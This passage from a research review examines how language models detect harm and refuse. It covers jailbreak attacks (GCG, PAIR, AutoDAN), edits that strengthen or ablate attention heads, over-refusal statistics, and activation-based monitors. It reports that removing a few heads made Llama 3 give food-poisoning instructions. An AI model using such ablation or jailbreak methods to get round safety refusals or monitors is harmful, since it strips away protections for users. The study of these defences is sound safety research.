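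The best layer for the probe also depended on the comparison. In a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, the probe worked best at layer 3 for the everyday instructions and at layer 20 for the *XSTest* prompts. This fits the earlier evidence that information about words becomes available before a judgment about the whole request.

Poor translation could explain part of the fall. Many harmless *XSTest* prompts depend on English double meanings, such as "killing" a process, and a literal translation can make them sound violent. Balani and Panda checked the translations by putting them back into English and comparing them with the originals, but a literal translation can pass this check. "Kill" may come back as "kill" even if no native speaker would use the translated word for software.

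*Decided Upstream, Written Late* studies Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. The study partly avoids the problem of easy comparisons by pairing each harmful prompt with a matched harmless one. The model refuses less reliably in the Indian languages, yet at layer 11 of 19 (relative depth 0.61), the harm directions for English and the five Indian languages tested had a cosine similarity of about 0.90.

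A detector tied to English spellings couldn't produce this match, but a detector for the concept of a bomb could, since a multilingual model may represent the English and Hindi words for "bomb" in similar ways. Translation is therefore a strong test of whether the detector depends on particular words, but a weaker test of whether the model judges the whole request.

The cosine of 0.90 also measures only how closely the signals' directions match, not how strong the signals are. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts was 37.4 units long in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. A probe was about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. The harm signal is present in all the languages, but it is weaker in the Indian languages, where the model refuses less.

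To test whether a stronger signal would help, the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10 to harmful Indian-language prompts that the model had answered. Adding it once, while the model processed the prompt, raised the score for refusal tokens for about two layers, but the effect was gone by the output. Adding it again at every step of the response restored 65% of the refusals and made the model refuse only 4% of harmless prompts. A random direction of the same size restored about 13%. In this model, then, refusal develops as the model writes out its reasoning, and recognizing harm in the prompt isn't enough to cause it.

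The later steps may also differ between languages. In most layers, Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of 128 experts, which are alternative MLPs. The overlap between the experts most associated with harm in English and those most associated with it in Indian languages fell from 0.43 at layer 11 to 0.03 in the last layer (1 would be complete overlap). Overlap also fell in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English. The researchers suggest that using different experts in late layers allows refusal to fail in one language and work in another, but they haven't established that this causes the difference.

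## Strengthening the heads and reading them as a monitor

If detection heads respond to alarming words, strengthening them should increase refusals of both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. If they respond to harmful intent, only refusals of harmful requests should increase. Researchers have strengthened such heads to make models safer and weakened other heads to make models less cautious. Some researchers leave the model unchanged and use its internal signals to flag harmful requests, which tests how well those signals separate harm from alarming language.

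### Doubling the heads' output

Chu and colleagues edited the weights of their six models, without further training, to make the selected components add more to the residual stream. They doubled the output of the top 3% of detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads, and multiplied the output of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. They then attacked the models with GCG and with ADV-LLM, which uses a language model tuned to write jailbreaks, and used Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, to judge the responses. The table shows the average share of safe responses across the six models.

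| Components strengthened | GCG | ADV-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 9% |
| Detection heads | 66% | 36% |
| Refusal heads | 64% | 29% |
| Safety neurons | 72% | 34% |
| Detection and refusal heads | 75% | 50% |
| All three | 86% | 56% |

Doubling the detection heads alone helped about as much as doubling the refusal heads alone. Strengthening both kinds of head and the safety neurons helped most on average, but results varied by model. Under ADV-LLM, Qwen3 gave safe responses 50% of the time with stronger detection heads, but only 19% of the time when the refusal heads were also strengthened. Llama 3's rate fell from 89% with both kinds of head strengthened to 27% when the safety neurons were strengthened too.

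The Llama 3 results also leave doubt about why the edit works. Doubling the model's detection heads increased safe responses under GCG from 72% to 97%, yet in the patching experiment those heads had little effect on its refusal heads. They may affect refusal by another route, or doubling them may only have disrupted the attack, because GCG tailors its string to the original model and small changes can break it. SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly alters copies of the prompt and combines the answers, raised safe responses from 62% to 97% on average in three models, compared with 98% for the weight edit. Doubling randomly chosen heads would show how much of the gain comes from disruption alone, but Chu and colleagues report no such test.

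They also reran GCG on the edited models, using the best combination of components for each, so that the attack could adapt. Safe responses rose from 43.2% to 69.7% on average, a smaller gain than against the old strings. The edit also helped against attacks written in ordinary language. Safe responses rose from 39% to 57% under PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, and from 48% to 81% under AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts. Stronger heads can help against some rewording, although a reworded request may still contain alarming words.

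Chu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 1.7 percentage points on four standard benchmarks, though their results for the individual models average to about 2.0. Qwen2.5 lost about 4 points. Llama 2 became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity (lower is better) rising from 11.6 to 18.4.

Stronger scaling backfires. With both kinds of head multiplied by four, no model gave safe responses to more than 8% of GCG attacks. A milder setting, with detection heads tripled and refusal heads doubled, had already cut Qwen3's score on the MMLU exam from 73% to 43%. Extreme scaling probably damages the model's general abilities, so many of the "unsafe" responses may be of little use to anyone.

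### More refusals of harmless requests

To check for over-refusal, Chu and colleagues gave the original and edited models 1,000 harmless *OR-Bench* prompts. The table shows these results alongside those for the new GCG attacks. The last figure in each group is the factor by which the odds changed.

| Model | Safe under attack: before | After | Odds | Harmless refused: before | After | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
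| Llama 3 8B | 77% | 98% | ×15 | 38.8% | 45.3% | ×1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53% | 87% | ×5.9 | 69.4% | 64.2% | ×0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 62% | ×2.9 | 31.6% | 48.3% | ×2.0 |
| Guanaco 7B | 10% | 18% | ×2.0 | 19.7% | 26.2% | ×1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30% | 70% | ×5.4 | 18.8% | 28.0% | ×1.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53% | 83% | ×4.3 | 26.1% | 35.9% | ×1.6 |

(For Qwen3 under attack, Chu and colleagues also give 89%, but only 83% fits their average.)

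Refusals of harmless prompts rose in five models and fell in Llama 2, which had started with by far the highest rate. Chu and colleagues infer that the edit sharpens a semantic boundary between harmful and harmless requests and doesn't cause blanket refusal. But a sharper boundary should reduce these refusals or at least keep them level. The five increases look more like a lower threshold, with less evidence of harm needed to trigger a refusal.

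In every model, the edit raised the odds of a safe response under attack by more than it raised the odds of refusing a harmless prompt. This gives their reading some support, since it means the edit doesn't push equally towards refusal on all prompts. But the comparison favours the edit, because a response can be safe without being a refusal, and an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to detecting harm.

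Multiplying a head's output by a constant also can't make that head better at telling prompts apart. In Qwen3, doubling the detection heads' output raises their average contribution from 0.276 to 0.552 on harmful prompts and from 0.082 to 0.164 on alarming harmless ones, before any effects on later layers. If a model refused whenever the heads contributed more than 0.15, doubling would make it refuse an alarming harmless prompt with the average contribution. The edit can help the model distinguish the two kinds of prompt only if these heads separate them better than the rest of the network does.

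The rise in over-refusal is weak evidence for the keyword account, even though the account predicts it. The edited models also had stronger refusal heads, which would probably increase refusals of borderline prompts whatever the detection heads respond to. Chu and colleagues don't report over-refusal with only the detection heads doubled. They also counted refusals by searching for set phrases. Their list for a similar check includes "However" and "Instead", which are common in helpful answers. If they used the same list here, the reported rates could be too high.

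### Turning heads down

*Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) describes the opposite edit, scaling down the output of "hypersensitive" heads, which attend more strongly to harmless nouns in alarming but safe requests than to the nouns in unsafe ones. This reduced over-refusal and largely preserved safety. Selecting heads by their response to verbs or to the last token weakened safety much more than selecting them by their response to nouns.

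This is better evidence that some heads contribute to refusal by reacting to words in the wrong context. But they may not be the detection heads that Chu and colleagues found, because a head that attends equally to harmless and harmful nouns would get a low detection score. The study also traces over-refusal mainly to an intermediate stage of processing, where the model relates the nouns to the rest of the request, so it gives little support for an early trigger.

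### A detector that reads hundreds of components

Yin and colleagues built a detector from the harm signals that remain in a model after a successful jailbreak. At the end of the instruction, they measure how far each component's output points along the refusal direction and compare this with its usual value on harmless prompts:

z = (output along the refusal direction − harmless average) / harmless standard deviation

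They keep the components that best separate harmful from harmless examples, average the m highest values of z for the new prompt, and flag the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The method requires no gradient training but does require labeled prompts to choose the components, m and the threshold.

They scored the detector on ten test collections by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on the harmful and harmless classes. F1 combines the share of prompts assigned to a class that belong there with the share of that class the detector finds, and 1.0 is perfect. The average score, weighted by collection size, was 0.888 for Llama 3 8B and 0.752 for Llama 2 7B. Using the models' own refusals as the detector gave 0.797 and 0.664. WildGuard, a separate model trained to classify harmful prompts, scored 0.880.

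The SALAD-Bench collection supplies about 39% of the prompts and accounts for much of the gap between the two Llama models. The detector scored 0.964 on it with Llama 3 but 0.649 with Llama 2.

Both models contain more usable information about harm than their refusals show, but that information isn't concentrated in a few early heads. The Llama 3 detector averages 875 values from a pool of 1,055 components, which must include more than attention heads because the model has only 1,024 of them. The Llama 2 detector averages 151 values from a pool of 722.

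The detector is much weaker on prompts that only sound harmful. On a difficult set of *OR-Bench* prompts, the Llama 3 version correctly passed 41.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 32.9% for the model itself, but it still flagged more than half of them. Combining hundreds of signals doesn't stop the detector from confusing requests that sound harmful with requests that are, which suggests that many components make the same error.

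### Missed harm and unheeded harm

Sentinel, a method by Weng and colleagues, uses two scores because a single harm score can't show why a model answered a harmful request. The recognition score averages the outputs of harmfulness probes on selected attention layers. The refusal-writing score averages how much selected MLPs push towards refusal. Both scores should be low if the model didn't detect the harm, but only the refusal-writing score should be low if it did and the detection didn't lead to refusal.

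In three models, both scores averaged high for plain harmful requests that the model refused and low for ordinary requests that it answered. Jailbreaks made with ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and wraps it in another task, had the lowest recognition scores and succeeded most often. PAIR and AutoDAN jailbreaks had higher recognition scores but still produced little refusal writing, so the models seemed to detect the harm without this leading to refusal. Harmless *XSTest* prompts that the models wrongly refused had higher values for both scores than those they answered, but their recognition scores were still lower than those of plain harmful requests.

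Diagnosing missed harm this way requires the probes to work on unfamiliar phrasing, but Wang and colleagues found that probes often fail on it. A low recognition score for ReNeLLM could therefore mean that the probe missed harm the model had recognized. The scores also don't measure early detectors, because they are based only on layers beyond the first third of the network.

Weng and colleagues ran a practical test on eight models, using a classifier trained on the layer-by-layer values behind the two scores. Before the model answers, the classifier determines whether to add a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both, or neither. They tested it mainly on requests that each model had previously handled wrongly, so the error rates without a reminder are very high.

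| Reminder | Jailbreaks answered | Ordinary requests refused | Wrongly refused requests still refused | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 0% | 89% | 62% |
| Always safety | 30% | 3% | 85% | 40% |
| Always helpfulness | 68% | 0% | 60% | 43% |
| Chosen from recognition only | 40% | 0% | 74% | 38% |
| Chosen from refusal writing only | 37% | 0% | 67% | 35% |
| Chosen from both | 35% | 0% | 56% | 30% |

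Using both signals worked better than using either alone, so they carry different information. But when Weng and colleagues reduced each signal to its average, the error rose to 39.3%, about the same as always adding the safety reminder (39.5%). Most of the benefit therefore comes from layer-by-layer detail rather than the simple distinction between missed and unheeded harm. They never split versions of the same request between the training and test sets, but both sets contained the same families of attack, so the results don't show how well the method would handle a new kind of disguise.

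Sentinel and the detector from Yin and colleagues both need access to a model's activations, so people who can only use a commercial model through its interface can't run them. Both need little extra computation because they read values the model already computes. Neither was tested against attackers who knew about the monitor and tried to fool it.

### Spreading safety over more heads

Relying on a few detectors gives an attacker a small target. In Llama 3 8B, pushing eight heads away from refusal undid most refusals. In a smaller test on Llama 3 70B, Yin and colleagues needed about 40 heads for a similar effect, and pushing eight did almost nothing. But the larger model has five times as many heads, so the share is about 0.8% in both.

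Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to remove this weak point through training. They first ranked heads by the size of their output along the refusal direction and removed the highest-ranked ones. With the top 50 removed, Llama 3 8B gave instructions for poisoning food that it had previously refused to give. In Llama 2 7B, several of the heads that ranked high on every prompt were in layers 12 and 16 (relative depths 0.39 and 0.52), much deeper than the layer 2 head that Zhou and colleagues found in the same model.

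They then fine-tuned four models on 256 harmful instructions while randomly switching off half of the heads at each step. No small group of heads was reliably available, so the models had to learn to refuse using many different groups. To preserve helpfulness, the training also included ordinary instructions with all heads active.

After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as the top heads were removed. The models also resisted attacks better. Under the stronger version of AutoDAN, harmful answers fell from 71% to 0% in Llama 2 and from 100% to 21% in Qwen2 7B. But the main comparison is with the original models, not with models given the same extra training without the random switching, so some of the improvement could come from the additional training on refusals.

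Unlike the weight edit, this training barely changed over-refusal. On difficult harmless *OR-Bench* prompts, refusals rose from 79% to 81% in Llama 2 and fell slightly in the other three models. A model can therefore become more resistant to attacks without becoming more sensitive to alarming prompts. But Llama 2 still refused most of these harmless requests, so spreading refusal over more heads did not teach it to distinguish them from harmful ones.
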